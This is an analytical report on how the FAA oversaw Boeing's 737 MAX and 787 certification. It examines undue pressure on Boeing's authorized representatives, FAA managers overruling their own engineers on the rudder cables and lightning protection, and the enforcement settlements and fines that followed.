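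The auditors also found that FAA engineers and inspectors were not fully directing their checks at the greatest risks, because they lacked the guidance, tools and data analysis to do so. According to the House committee's summary of the audit, much of what these staff found was minor, such as paperwork errors, and often unrelated to problems that could cause the loss of a critical system.

This finding weakens the argument that the FAA needed only more people. Inspectors can spot a missing signature with a checklist, but they need to understand the system and have time to question its designers before they can recognize that a safety analysis rests on a bad assumption about how pilots will react. If the FAA had doubled the number of inspectors without changing what they looked for, they might mainly have found more paperwork errors.

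AIN's *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015) reported that the FAA was already developing a new risk-based oversight process and hoped to have it in place within months. The 2021 audit found that the agency, which had certified the MAX in the meantime, had still not put such an approach into practice for ODAs.

### The unions' warning

In 2015 industry representatives urged the FAA to expand the ODA program, while union representatives told Congress's audit office that the agency had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its existing designees. The disagreement grew sharper when the FAA planned to reorganize its Aircraft Certification Service. The agency wanted to manage safety risks better, but also to make approvals faster and their timing more predictable. Under the plan, the FAA and manufacturers would first agree how the manufacturers would show compliance, and the FAA would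 later check whether the manufacturers' internal systems were working.

On 6 February 2017 three unions representing FAA engineers, safety specialists and other staff published a dissenting report and sent it to Dorenda Baker, the director of the service. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They objected mainly to moving effort from checks before certification to audits afterwards, which they called "a fundamentally flawed concept".

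The unions argued that the FAA could do this safely only if companies made correct findings without a second check. They said it was contrary to human nature to expect that of a business with a lot of money at stake, and that Boeing's ODA had not performed well enough to justify it. An audit months or years later was also unlikely to find an unsafe feature. If auditors examine one approval in 20, for example, they have a one-in-20 chance of picking a single bad one, and they still have to recognize the mistake. By the time of the audit, the manufacturer may have delivered hundreds of aircraft. Passengers are exposed to the danger until someone finds it, and the whole fleet then needs an expensive repair.

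The reorganization the unions opposed cannot explain what happened on the MAX, because the FAA carried it out in July 2017, four months after certifying the aircraft. But the unions also wrote that the Boeing oversight office was already "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs" and did not devote significant resources to oversight. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work, but the inspector general's auditors, who had no such interest, came to a similar view in 2021. They found that the office's engineers were still struggling to combine certification with oversight, in a culture driven by the demand to meet certification schedules.

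## Schedule and management pressure on the representatives

Boeing's authorized representatives faced the same certification deadlines as the FAA's engineers, but their employer had promised the aircraft to airlines. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the representatives about pressure. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had encountered what they perceived as potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Congress got the results from an individual, not through Boeing's formal handover of documents, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*.

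### Forms of undue pressure

When Boeing presented the results to staff, it defined undue pressure as "unwarranted, excessive, or unjustifiable force, coercion, or bullying" of people doing delegated work. Those words suggest only crude cases, but the company's examples went further and included giving a representative too little time. Pressure could take several forms:

- A manager could demand an approval outright, or go "shopping", as Boeing's presentation put it, for a representative who would agree. Levenson, the repair contractor, described a direct demand.
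- A manager could threaten someone's pay or promotion. Boeing's examples included using salary planning to bully representatives.
- Boeing could give a representative conflicting duties, such as preparing the company's evidence that a design complied and then accepting that evidence for the FAA.
- A program could set a deadline too short for a proper review.
- Colleagues could explain a concern away by persuading the representative that it broke no rule.

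Boeing's examples of pressure did not include explaining a concern away, perhaps because this looks like ordinary engineering. Colleagues who know a system well are often right that a worry is unfounded. But the representative's question about false sensor data and MCAS was dismissed this way, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's account gives no sign that managers threatened anyone. The practice continued after the MAX project. In 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, a representative told the FAA about often having to stand up to specialists who called the representative's position flawed.

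Boeing was more open about conflicting duties. It explained in its presentation that it usually relied on its senior specialists to develop cheaper ways of showing compliance, and that development programs wanted them to challenge established practice. When these specialists were also representatives, Boeing said, "lines are frequently blurred". It gave ensuring that a design complied with all the applicable rules as an example of a business goal that could cause trouble. An engineer with that goal would do badly at their company job if, as a representative, they found that the design did not comply.

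The presentation advised managers to have someone else prepare the company's evidence and to consider letting representatives report to someone outside the aircraft program. The advice was sensible, but managers did not have to follow it.

### The survey of November 2016

By 28 November, 523 people had responded, about a third of Boeing's representatives if all of them were invited. Bloomberg reported that they worked on a range of airliners, not just the MAX.

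| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I understand what is and is not undue pressure | 93% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |
| I am comfortable raising it with my own management | 90% |
| I am comfortable raising it with the safety and airworthiness group | 92% |
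| I am comfortable raising it with the ODA administrators | 90% |
| I am confident the process will deal with the issue effectively | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report it | 29% |
| The FAA treats me fairly and professionally | 98% |

The 39 percent amounts to about 204 people. Of these, 20 percent had encountered such a situation once and 65 percent a few times. Another 11 percent had encountered it several times and 4 percent frequently, together roughly 30 people.

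In places, the House committee's report says that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure. But the survey question was about perceiving potential pressure, which someone can do even if nobody ends up applying any. The 24 percent figure, about 126 people, is better evidence of experience. It may be too low, since that question covered only pressure from outside a person's direct reporting structure and so left out pressure from their own managers.

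Boeing summarized the survey's written comments, in which respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion between the roles of representative and company specialist. Respondents tended to think that their direct managers understood undue pressure and that the problem came from more senior managers. Some said that representatives handled these situations themselves and did not need to escalate them. The survey had no question about which kind of pressure people had faced, so there are no percentages for threats, deadlines or conflicting duties.

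The survey comments singled out the 787 program and the division that provides services to airlines as areas of concern. The survey is good evidence about Boeing's ODA unit as a whole but weaker evidence about the MAX team, because Boeing's summary did not name the MAX. The concern about the 787 looks well founded, since the FAA later proposed penalties over pressure on representatives at the South Carolina plant that builds it (Werfelman, 2020).

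The sample may also be skewed, but the direction is unclear because people with a grievance had more reason to respond and people who feared consequences had less. Some respondents complained that they could not give a neutral answer, so the percentages include people who had to pick a side.

When members of Congress asked about the 39 percent in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. But people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to. At least 19 percent of respondents were both comfortable raising pressure with their own managers and concerned about the consequences of reporting it, assuming everyone answered both questions. They may have trusted their immediate managers but not more senior ones, which would fit the written comments.

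The MAX program's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, and its general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, also played down the problem. They told the House committee's staff in May 2020 that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. In their defense, the survey did not single out the MAX. But they were company managers rather than FAA representatives, and they were badly placed to know how much pressure there was, because respondents traced it to senior managers and often did not report it upwards.

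The FAA interviewed about 50 representatives between August 2016 and January 2017. According to Boeing's summary, the agency found no instance of undue pressure that the company had failed to address, which leaves open whether it found pressure that Boeing had addressed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later reported signs of undue pressure, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities and an environment that did not support the FAA's requirements.

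In response to the survey, Boeing planned a clearer definition, better training, and a reporting system that would let anyone submit a concern and would track what happened next. It expected to have the new reporting procedure and software in the second quarter of 2017, after the FAA had certified the MAX.

### Where the pressure came from

Boeing launched the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's best-known jet. Orders for the MAX peaked at more than 5,000 in 2018, and the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each plane. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but that this pressure "never, never takes priority over safety". It could still affect safety work without anyone deciding to put it first, because when a program promises an early delivery date, each review has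 to fit into the time that remains.

Leverkuhn had countdown clocks installed in the conference room where the program's senior managers held their reviews. The clocks counted down to the first time the aircraft would have electrical power in the factory and to its first flight. Leverkuhn told the House committee's staff that the clocks were "an excitement generator", though he also said one of the program's mantras was the value of a day. Teal remembered them as a way to keep everyone on schedule.

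Countdown clocks in management meetings could affect engineering decisions through the managers who attended. If a representative wanted another test before first flight, for example, a manager would have had to justify the delay at those meetings. But the clocks cannot explain pressure on the later certification work, because they counted down to the first flight, which took place in late January 2016, about two months before Boeing redesigned MCAS and ten months before the survey. They are better evidence of the program leaders' priorities than of what any representative decided.

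The promise about pilot training had a more direct effect on the design. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the previous generation of 737, the NG, to move to the MAX without simulator time, which is expensive and takes crews away from flying. Boeing made this a program directive, which called for "Level B" training that pilots could complete on a computer. In 2014, years before the FAA decided what training pilots would need, Boeing was marketing the MAX as an aircraft with "no simulator required", according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, the House members who led the investigation.

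In May 2015 the FAA's training specialists told agency managers that they had reason to believe Level B would be insufficient. They also complained that Boeing had been arguing with the FAA's Boeing oversight office for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of the effect on pilot training. Boeing's promise to airlines had thus become part of a dispute over which safety rules the aircraft should meet. In August 2016 the FAA gave Boeing provisional approval for Level B.

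Boeing also had a financial incentive to avoid simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, a major 737 customer, made it liable for $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. Moody's estimated that this was 7 to 8 percent of the profit on each aircraft. Most engineers would never have read the contract, but the training directive passed the same incentive on to them.

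In September 2016 Boeing gave an internal award to Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, and his team for their work on the Level B course, which helped the company keep its promise that pilots moving from the NG would not need simulator training. The following March, Forkner told a sales colleague that there would be no simulator requirement for these pilots. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote, adding that the company would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. Forkner was promoting Boeing's position on training rather than evaluating it on the FAA's behalf.

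The worry about training affected at least one decision by an authorized representative. Notes from a Boeing meeting in June 2013 included a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The team decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe the system externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moves the stabilizer automatically. The House committee found that a representative approved this. Boeing's lawyer wrote in 2020 that the team had simply agreed to keep the name, and did not mention the external description.

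There is no evidence that anyone threatened or hurried the representative, who may have thought the description was accurate. The episode probably would not have counted as undue pressure under Boeing's definition. But the company's commercial reason for playing down the system was in the record, and the representative, acting for the FAA, approved the wording anyway.

### The rejected airspeed system

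The decision not to install synthetic airspeed on the MAX shows how training and cost could affect the design before a representative had anything to approve. An aircraft normally calculates its speed through the air by comparing the pressure in small forward-facing tubes with the pressure of the surrounding air. If part of that system fails, the aircraft's computers can no longer calculate the speed, and the pilots may stall the aircraft or lose control. A synthetic airspeed system provides a backup estimate based on GPS ground speed, the angle of attack, the last known wind, and the direction the nose is pointing.

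Boeing had already made the feature standard on the 787. In February 2013, a 737 technical pilot objected to doing the same on the MAX because it would drastically change an emergency checklist that crews must memorize. The pilot wrote that a standard system would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

Some Boeing engineers kept pressing for synthetic airspeed. In March 2014 an internal document recommended it for the 737 NG and the MAX as one of eight changes to reduce losses of control. Between 2002 and 2011, loss-of-control accidents on Boeing aircraft had killed 1,493 people on board and 80 others. According to the document, the 737 was the only Boeing model that could not replace faulty air data on a display with correct data.

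Curtis Ewbank, one of the engineers who wanted the system, later filed an internal complaint. According to press accounts cited by the House committee, he wrote that managers had considered the idea three times and rejected it because of cost and pilot training, with Teal making the final decision. Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until the press reported it. The technical pilot's email supports the complaint on training. The evidence on cost depends more on Ewbank's own account, including his report that a manager argued against the feature in 2015 by saying that people had to die before Boeing would change things. Ewbank was proposing a design for Boeing rather than approving one for the FAA.

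Synthetic airspeed probably would not have prevented the crashes. The system uses angle-of-attack data, so losing its estimate could have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. But the Ethiopian Airlines pilots correctly diagnosed the sensor failure without the system and still could not save the aircraft. Synthetic airspeed also would not, by itself, have stopped MCAS from relying on one sensor.

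Giving the representatives more independence could not have saved Ewbank's proposal either. Leverkuhn told the House staff that the program sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because they added "functionality that wasn't required". A representative's job was to determine whether a design met the rules, so one could not insist on a feature that the rules did not require. The laws against interfering with representatives therefore did not protect an engineer like Ewbank, because managers could reject his proposal before any finding of compliance was due.

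### The Senate's witnesses

The Senate's whistleblower report opens with a chapter on undue pressure, but only one of its seven named witnesses described doing delegated work for the FAA, and he worked for the engine maker GE Aviation, not Boeing.

| Witness | Job | Acted for the FAA? |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Bickeboeller | Senior engineer at Boeing | Not in the supplier work he described |
| Curtis Ewbank | Former Boeing engineer | Not in the dispute over synthetic airspeed |
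| Ed Pierson | Former senior manager at Boeing | No |
| Richard Kucera | Former GE Aviation engineer | Yes, as a member of GE's ODA unit |
| Michael Collins | Former FAA engineer | Yes, as an FAA employee |
| Mike Dostert | FAA engineer | Yes, as an FAA employee |
| Joe Jacobsen | Former FAA engineer | Yes, as an FAA employee |

Ed Pierson managed production support at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. He held no delegated authority and had no part in designing the aircraft. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, to warn that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established processes. With 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory, Pierson recommended temporarily shutting down the production line. Campbell replied that quality came before schedule.

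Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing continued to raise production, from 47 aircraft a month towards 52, and Pierson retired early that August.

The House committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. He wrote his warning 15 months after the FAA had certified the design, so it is not evidence of what happened during certification. It may be more relevant to Boeing's manufacturing representatives, who also worked under the company's production schedules, but Pierson was not describing their decisions.

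Bickeboeller's account shows that schedule pressure at Boeing predated the MAX. From 2008 his job was to check that 787 suppliers kept proper control of their designs and parts. He found that some wing parts on Boeing's engineering list were missing from the manufacturer's list and from the wing itself. The FAA later confirmed this finding. He told the Senate committee that managers often wanted problems resolved quickly without correcting the root cause, and that Boeing removed him from assignments when compliance conflicted with deliveries. The FAA's confirmation makes his account of the parts credible, but his explanation for the removals is harder to verify because it depends on what his managers intended.

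Kucera saw firsthand how a company could pressure someone acting for the FAA. He led a division of GE's ODA unit and inspected engines to check that they matched their approved designs. When he examined the GE9X, an engine for Boeing's 777X, he found 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve. His supervisor was also the lead administrator of GE's ODA, the same overlap of roles as at Boeing.

In March 2021, Kucera said, a human resources representative threatened him with dismissal and told him he was going on a "coaching plan". Under the written plan, he could lose his job if his performance did not improve. It also required him to plan and carry out the inspections for another GE engine, the Catalyst. At a meeting in May, he asked whether he would "own" the inspection plan, and his supervisor said yes. Kucera objected that this would make him responsible for completing the inspections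 on schedule while also deciding, for the FAA, whether the engine passed.

He described both a threat to his job and conflicting duties. The Senate committee had a copy of the coaching plan, which supports what he said about the Catalyst and the risk of dismissal. The link to the GE9X discrepancies depends more on his interpretation, since an employer can have other reasons for criticizing an engineer. The events took place at another company two years after the second crash, so they are not evidence about the MAX. However, an FAA survey that year found that 35 percent of respondents in Boeing's own ODA had concerns about undue influence.

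Kucera also described a less overt way for managers to delay or reduce the FAA's inspections, by controlling how employees spent their time. GE had one ODA unit member in Prague to inspect the Catalyst, and Kucera said that this person's other duties left too little time to do the FAA's work properly. Elsewhere in GE, managers could refuse to release inspectors for ODA work, and the company did not let Kucera overrule them.

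## How the FAA handled disputes with Boeing and complaints of pressure

A representative who refused an approval needed the support of FAA managers if Boeing took the matter to them. The best-documented disputes of this kind involved the FAA's own engineers, who had more standing at the agency than any representative and whom Boeing could not dismiss. In two of these disputes, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers accepted Boeing's position against their engineers' advice. Neither issue contributed to the MAX crashes, but a representative who saw those decisions would have had little reason to expect the managers' support.

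### The 737 MAX rudder cables

Pilots control a 737's rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin, through cables. If an engine breaks apart and its casing does not contain the fragments, they could sever the cables. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines to the rudder and other controls. The aircraft crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. Federal rules require manufacturers to minimize this hazard, and in 1997 the FAA issued guidance that applied the lessons of the crash.

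That year the FAA let the 737 NG keep its existing cable layout. But it warned Boeing that more thrust or new engines would lead to another review, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The MAX had new, larger engines.

According to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen (2019) to Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, a manager in the Transport Airplane Directorate, the FAA division responsible for airliners, wrote in March 2014 that Boeing had not adequately protected the MAX's cables, although it had agreed to follow the latest guidance. Boeing argued that changes would be impractical and cited the effect on "resources and program schedules". The directorate found this unacceptable and said it would require Boeing to protect the cables.

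In 2015, the FAA drafted an issue paper, a formal statement of its position, that let Boeing try to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to concur. DeFazio's staff heard that so many refusals on a single issue were virtually unprecedented.

The dispute then went to the FAA's internal safety review process. A four-member oversight board, which included the engineer Michael Collins, set up a panel of four other engineers and two managers. On 13 January 2017 the panel recommended telling Boeing that there was too little information to determine whether the design complied. It also found that two design changes were practical. Collins later described a stronger conclusion to Congress, saying the panel had decided that the proposed method fell below the required level of safety.

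The board agreed with the panel, but the FAA certified the MAX in March anyway. The directorate formally upheld its issue paper on 30 June, more than five months after the panel reported.

The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who opposed the position that management accepted: 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. When a senator asked about the dispute in July 2019, Ali Bahrami, by then the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, said that managers had based their decision on all the data and that "one or two individuals" disliked it. Senators Susan Collins and Jack Reed questioned that description in a letter from the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2019). Bahrami's description is hard to reconcile with six formal refusals to concur, let alone 18 opponents.

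Management gave few technical reasons. In the issue paper, the FAA noted the "excellent" service history of the engine on the previous 737 and said it expected the MAX's engine to have a similarly low rate of such failures. DeFazio and Larsen called this argument nonsensical because the new engine was a different and unproven design, though they acknowledged that the statement was not part of the finding of compliance. The review panel had also rejected the older engine's record as evidence. The final reply to the oversight board was procedural, stating that the deciding official had considered the board's recommendations and determined that the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures.

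There was a reasonable case for leaving the cables alone. The rule requires manufacturers to minimize the hazard, not eliminate it, so someone has to judge how much redesign is worth the cost, and the FAA had accepted the layout before. But management needed to explain why the two changes its own panel considered practical were not worth making, and the House committee found no substantive and persuasive rebuttal.

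In *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner*, Gates lists the cables among several older design details that FAA engineers wanted Boeing to fix before certification but that managers at both Boeing and the FAA let through. Boeing told him that it had properly considered the issue and that the FAA had thoroughly reviewed it.

Boeing also argued impracticality to avoid installing a modern crew-alerting system on the MAX. Such a system displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to tell the FAA that the cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit. They wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story", and they wanted "buy-in" for their case from the authorized representatives, who were supposed to judge Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA granted the exception.

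### Lightning protection on the 787

More than half of the 787 is carbon-fiber composite, which conducts electricity much less well than metal. A lightning strike on the wing could cause a spark inside and ignite fuel vapor, so the FAA required Boeing to show that such an ignition was "extremely improbable". Here, that meant no more than three times in a billion flight hours, according to Gates (2019), in *A change in a 787 safety system prompts regulatory whiplash*.

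Most of the metal fasteners in the original wing had three layers of protection: an insulating cap on the outside, copper foil in the wing skin to spread the current, and a collar that gave a tight fit. In 2014 Boeing stopped fitting the outside caps, which cracked in service and were expensive for airlines to maintain. Its own engineers approved that change with minimal FAA involvement. In late 2018 Boeing decided to drop the foil as well, which would save weight and money. An FAA engineer told Gates that this left about 90 percent of the fasteners as possible single points of failure.

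Much of the dispute was about how to add up the risks. When the FAA first certified the 787, it let Boeing exclude from the total some parts that had no backup protection. These parts were in "Zone 3", the areas that lightning is least likely to hit, where the FAA considered the risk very low. In December 2018 SAE International, an engineering association that sets industry standards, used reports of more than 1,000 lightning strikes to reclassify the area behind the engines as Zone 3, which put almost the entire fuel tank in that zone.

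The FAA's specialists argued that so many more parts now lacked a backup that Boeing had to redo the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each unprotected fastener had a one-in-10-trillion chance per flight hour of igniting the fuel. A hundred of them would add one chance in 100 billion, which is small enough to ignore, but 30,000 would use up the whole allowance of three in a billion.

On 22 February 2019 the Boeing oversight office formally rejected the change. Boeing, which had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, appealed. The two sides met on 27 February, and FAA management reversed the decision on 1 March.

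According to DeFazio and Larsen, a Boeing official reportedly said at the meeting that company employees had discussed the matter with the associate administrator for aviation safety. Bahrami, who held that post, told the House committee's staff in December 2019 that he had known nothing about the issue until the committee raised it that November. If the official did say this and Bahrami's account is accurate, the official was mistaken or exaggerating. The evidence for the official's remark is second-hand.

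Thomas Thorson, a senior FAA safety engineer, objected again in June. He wrote that Boeing had made errors in adding up the risks and that, once corrected, the ignition risk "would be classified as potentially unsafe." He also objected to delegating the safety assessment for the largest model, the 787-10, to Boeing. He wrote that the stated reason for delegating it was that the FAA could not keep up with the delivery schedule. The agency approved the change for the 787-10 on 28 June, and Boeing delivered one to the Dutch airline KLM the next day.

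The FAA told Gates that the managers who made the decision were "qualified safety experts with technical backgrounds". Dickson wrote to the House committee that the change had no unsafe features and complied with all requirements. Boeing pointed to the remaining layers of protection, including a system that fills the space above the fuel with inert gas. Airlines may fly for a limited time when that system is out of order.

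Management had a better case here than on the rudder cables, because the new lightning data were real and a nitrogen-filled tank is unlikely to explode. But the specialists had asked for a calculation, and management approved the change without waiting for it. In October 2019 the FAA told Boeing to assess the explosion risk numerically for every version of the 787 it had built, citing the combined effect of design changes, manufacturing errors and features that had worked less well than expected. Dickson denied that removing the foil had prompted this.

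The 40 sets of wings put FAA managers in a difficult position. Bahrami told the House staff that manufacturers can build whatever they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver it without approval. Boeing did not deliver any of the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change. An FAA official involved in the dispute saw building before approval as a way to game the system, because by the time the agency heard about the change, Boeing could argue that reversing it would cost millions and delay deliveries. Upholding an engineer's objection then cost much more than it would have at the design stage.

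### When managers overrule engineers

Managers have the right to overrule their specialists, and sometimes they should. A fuel-tank specialist focuses on the risks from fuel tanks, while a manager has to weigh those risks against many others. If any engineer could veto a design, the FAA might never certify an aircraft. But managers should answer the specialist's objection and give the specialist as good a chance of a hearing as the company.

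Boeing had the advantage in these two disputes. Its appeal over lightning protection took a week, and it could not deliver the altered aircraft until it won. The engineers who opposed the rudder cable decision waited months for an answer, and the FAA certified the MAX in the meantime. At a December 2019 hearing, DeFazio told Dickson that FAA specialists should never face "end runs by Boeing to their managers", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

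Events supported an FAA engineer in an earlier dispute, over the 787's lithium batteries, whereas no accident has shown who was right about the cables or the foil. Collins testified that the engineer had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which judged that the batteries complied without one. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel enclosure vented to the outside.

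The account of the engineer's proposal depends on Collins, a critic of FAA management. But his story fits what the agency later required, and the National Transportation Safety Board separately criticized the FAA for failing to spot the weakness during certification. The case shows why a manager who overrules an engineer should record a technical reason that others can check, although it does not show that engineers are usually right.

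### What FAA staff told MITRE

These disputes might have been exceptions. The best evidence on how common such experiences were is a survey of the FAA's Aviation Safety Organization, the branch that includes the certification service. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, conducted the survey between October 2019 and February 2020. It also interviewed 17 executives and labor leaders and held 25 focus groups in six cities.

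| View | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| External pressure gets in the way of safety decisions | Certification service | 56% |
| The FAA does not devote enough resources and staff to safety | Whole organization | 52% |
| Nobody will address safety concerns, so I do not report them | Whole organization | 49% |
| My front-line manager supports safety | Whole organization | 71% |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | Whole organization | 69% |

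MITRE concluded that the organization's central problem was how its senior leaders responded to industry pressure. One employee described meetings with Boeing as "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Another wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want", which fits the lightning appeal.

Only 1,814 of the 7,147 staff, or 25 percent, responded to the survey. The 49 percent of respondents who said they did not report concerns amount to about 890 people, or 12 percent of the organization. The true share could range from 12 percent, if none of the nonrespondents had failed to report concerns, to 87 percent, if all of them had. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey data are not enough to determine where. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

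Even with the low response rate, the lowest possible figure means that hundreds of people at the FAA kept concerns to themselves because they expected nothing to happen. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 18 percent of respondents said that they were comfortable reporting concerns but did not report them, so fear was not the obstacle for this group. By contrast, more of Boeing's representatives in the 2016 survey feared the consequences of reporting pressure than doubted that the process would work.

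### The turn to cooperative compliance

The FAA could also support representatives by punishing companies that pressured them. But in June 2015, while Boeing was developing the MAX, the agency adopted a policy that made punishment less likely, called the Compliance Philosophy and later the Compliance Program. When a company broke a safety rule, FAA staff would work with it to solve the problem and more often use counseling or training instead of civil penalties.

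The FAA expected this approach to deal with the root causes of violations. Many violations are honest mistakes or the result of poor procedures, and a fine alone does not correct either. Penalties can also encourage companies to hide problems from the regulator.

This reasoning applies less well to undue pressure. A manager who threatens to replace an inspector may understand the rules but ignore them because an aircraft is due for delivery. Training will not change that incentive, but a large enough penalty might.

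In August 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff had fallen by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019. The House committee cites this as evidence of weaker oversight. But the comparison starts three years before the policy began, so the policy may not explain the whole fall. The FAA also intended to issue fewer penalties, and the drop would be a good sign if companies were correcting problems earlier.

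The GAO found that only three of eight FAA offices had begun to evaluate the policy's effects. Two had not started, and three had no plans to, in one case because nobody at the agency had told the office to. The FAA had also moved much of the tracking from a central enforcement division to individual offices, which made it harder to see whether a company was repeating the same violation.

### The 2015 settlement

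By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. They covered problems such as millions of incorrectly shaped fasteners, tools left inside aircraft, and subcontractors who falsified certification records. In most cases, Boeing had failed to correct problems it knew about or to prevent them from recurring. The FAA and Boeing settled all 13 investigations that December in a five-year agreement.

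Boeing paid $12 million immediately and would owe up to $24 million more if it missed the agreement's targets. It promised to improve its internal processes and introduce a company-wide safety management system. The agreement also banned advocacy by the two top ODA leaders, because the FAA had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead.

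The deferred penalty was sensible because it gave Boeing a continuing reason to improve. The ban on advocacy was weaker because it restricted what two people could do but left them employed by Boeing, and it did not cover managers elsewhere in the company who could pressure representatives.

The agreement was in force for the last 14 months of the MAX's certification. In June 2019 the Washington Post reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not yet collected any of the additional $24 million.

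### Three extensions

In November 2018, shortly after the Lion Air crash but for unrelated reasons, the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied with a plan to correct the problem. The FAA rejected the reply.

The FAA sent Boeing a letter of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and rejected the company's response to that letter as well. It sent another letter of investigation in March 2020. All three investigations were still open when the Transportation Department's inspector general reported on them in June 2020, 19 months after the first letter.

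The FAA deserves some credit for refusing to accept inadequate answers. But Boeing lost little by asking for more time, and a representative under pressure in November 2018 would still have been waiting for a result in mid-2020.

### The South Carolina cases

On 5 August 2020 the FAA proposed two penalties totaling $1.25 million over events at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina. The dates suggest that the penalties resulted from the two letters of investigation.

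The larger penalty, about $1.07 million, concerned the ODA's structure and managers' behavior. The FAA (2020) said that from November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions. The agency alleged that Boeing had failed to put its ODA administrators in a position to represent the FAA's interests effectively. This resembled the problem the 2015 settlement was supposed to correct, and it began less than two years after the settlement took effect.

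The FAA also alleged that at least four managers had put pressure on ODA members between September 2018 and May 2019. They included the plant's vice president of 787 operations, a senior quality manager and the director of deliveries, Insurance Journal reported. Across the two cases, the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had:

- pressed ODA members to inspect an aircraft that was not ready for inspection;
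- harassed them to make them work faster;
- threatened to replace them;
- refused to interview a "highly qualified" ODA unit manager for a promotion because he had reported undue pressure.

The smaller penalty, $184,522, was for events on 26 February 2020, almost a year after the second MAX crash, when Boeing was under intense scrutiny. The FAA alleged that Boeing had failed to follow its quality procedures and had interfered with the inspection of a 787-9.

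In both cases, the FAA found that the representatives had done their duty despite the pressure and made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. This is good evidence that representatives could resist pressure. It is weaker evidence for design approvals, where a representative often has to judge an analysis and cannot simply check an aircraft against its drawings.

Boeing said that staff had reported the allegations properly and that the company had investigated them, disclosed them to the FAA and taken corrective action. If so, the internal reporting system worked better than its critics might expect. Boeing's account also gives some support to the FAA's cooperative policy, since a company that expects a heavy fine may be less willing to disclose pressure by its own managers.

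### What Boeing paid

Boeing settled the South Carolina cases in February 2021 for $1,217,854. The FAA agreed to drop the penalty for retaliation "based on further investigation of the adequacy of the evidence", and reduced the total by $33,333. The FAA no longer thought its evidence was good enough to pursue the charge, but the retaliation may still have happened. Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove because a company can have many reasons for not interviewing a candidate. The dropped charge might have mattered most to someone deciding whether to report pressure.

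The agency also collected $5.4 million of the $24 million in deferred penalties, less than a quarter, which brought the total to $6.6 million. The FAA (2021) announced that Boeing had missed some of its targets and that some of its managers had not given enough priority to following the rules. According to The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million for not fulfilling terms of long-running safety agreement*, an FAA lawyer wrote that the company had fallen short on half of the ten terms still pending and that its performance had in some cases "regressed".

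Boeing's gross profit in 2018, its best year, was nearly $20 billion. That is about $2.3 million an hour, counting nights and weekends.

| Payment | Amount | Time to earn it at the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial payment under the 2015 settlement | $12 million | 5 hours |
| Deferred penalties, 2021 | $5.4 million | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| South Carolina cases, 2021 | $1.2 million | 32 minutes |

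Gross profit exaggerates how easily Boeing could pay, because it leaves out costs such as research, administration and tax. A fairer test is to compare the fine with what a manager stood to gain by hurrying an inspection. The South Carolina penalty was roughly a tenth of Moody's estimate of what Boeing made on a single MAX, so it was negligible as a financial deterrent. In 2025 the FAA again proposed a fine that involved interference with representatives.

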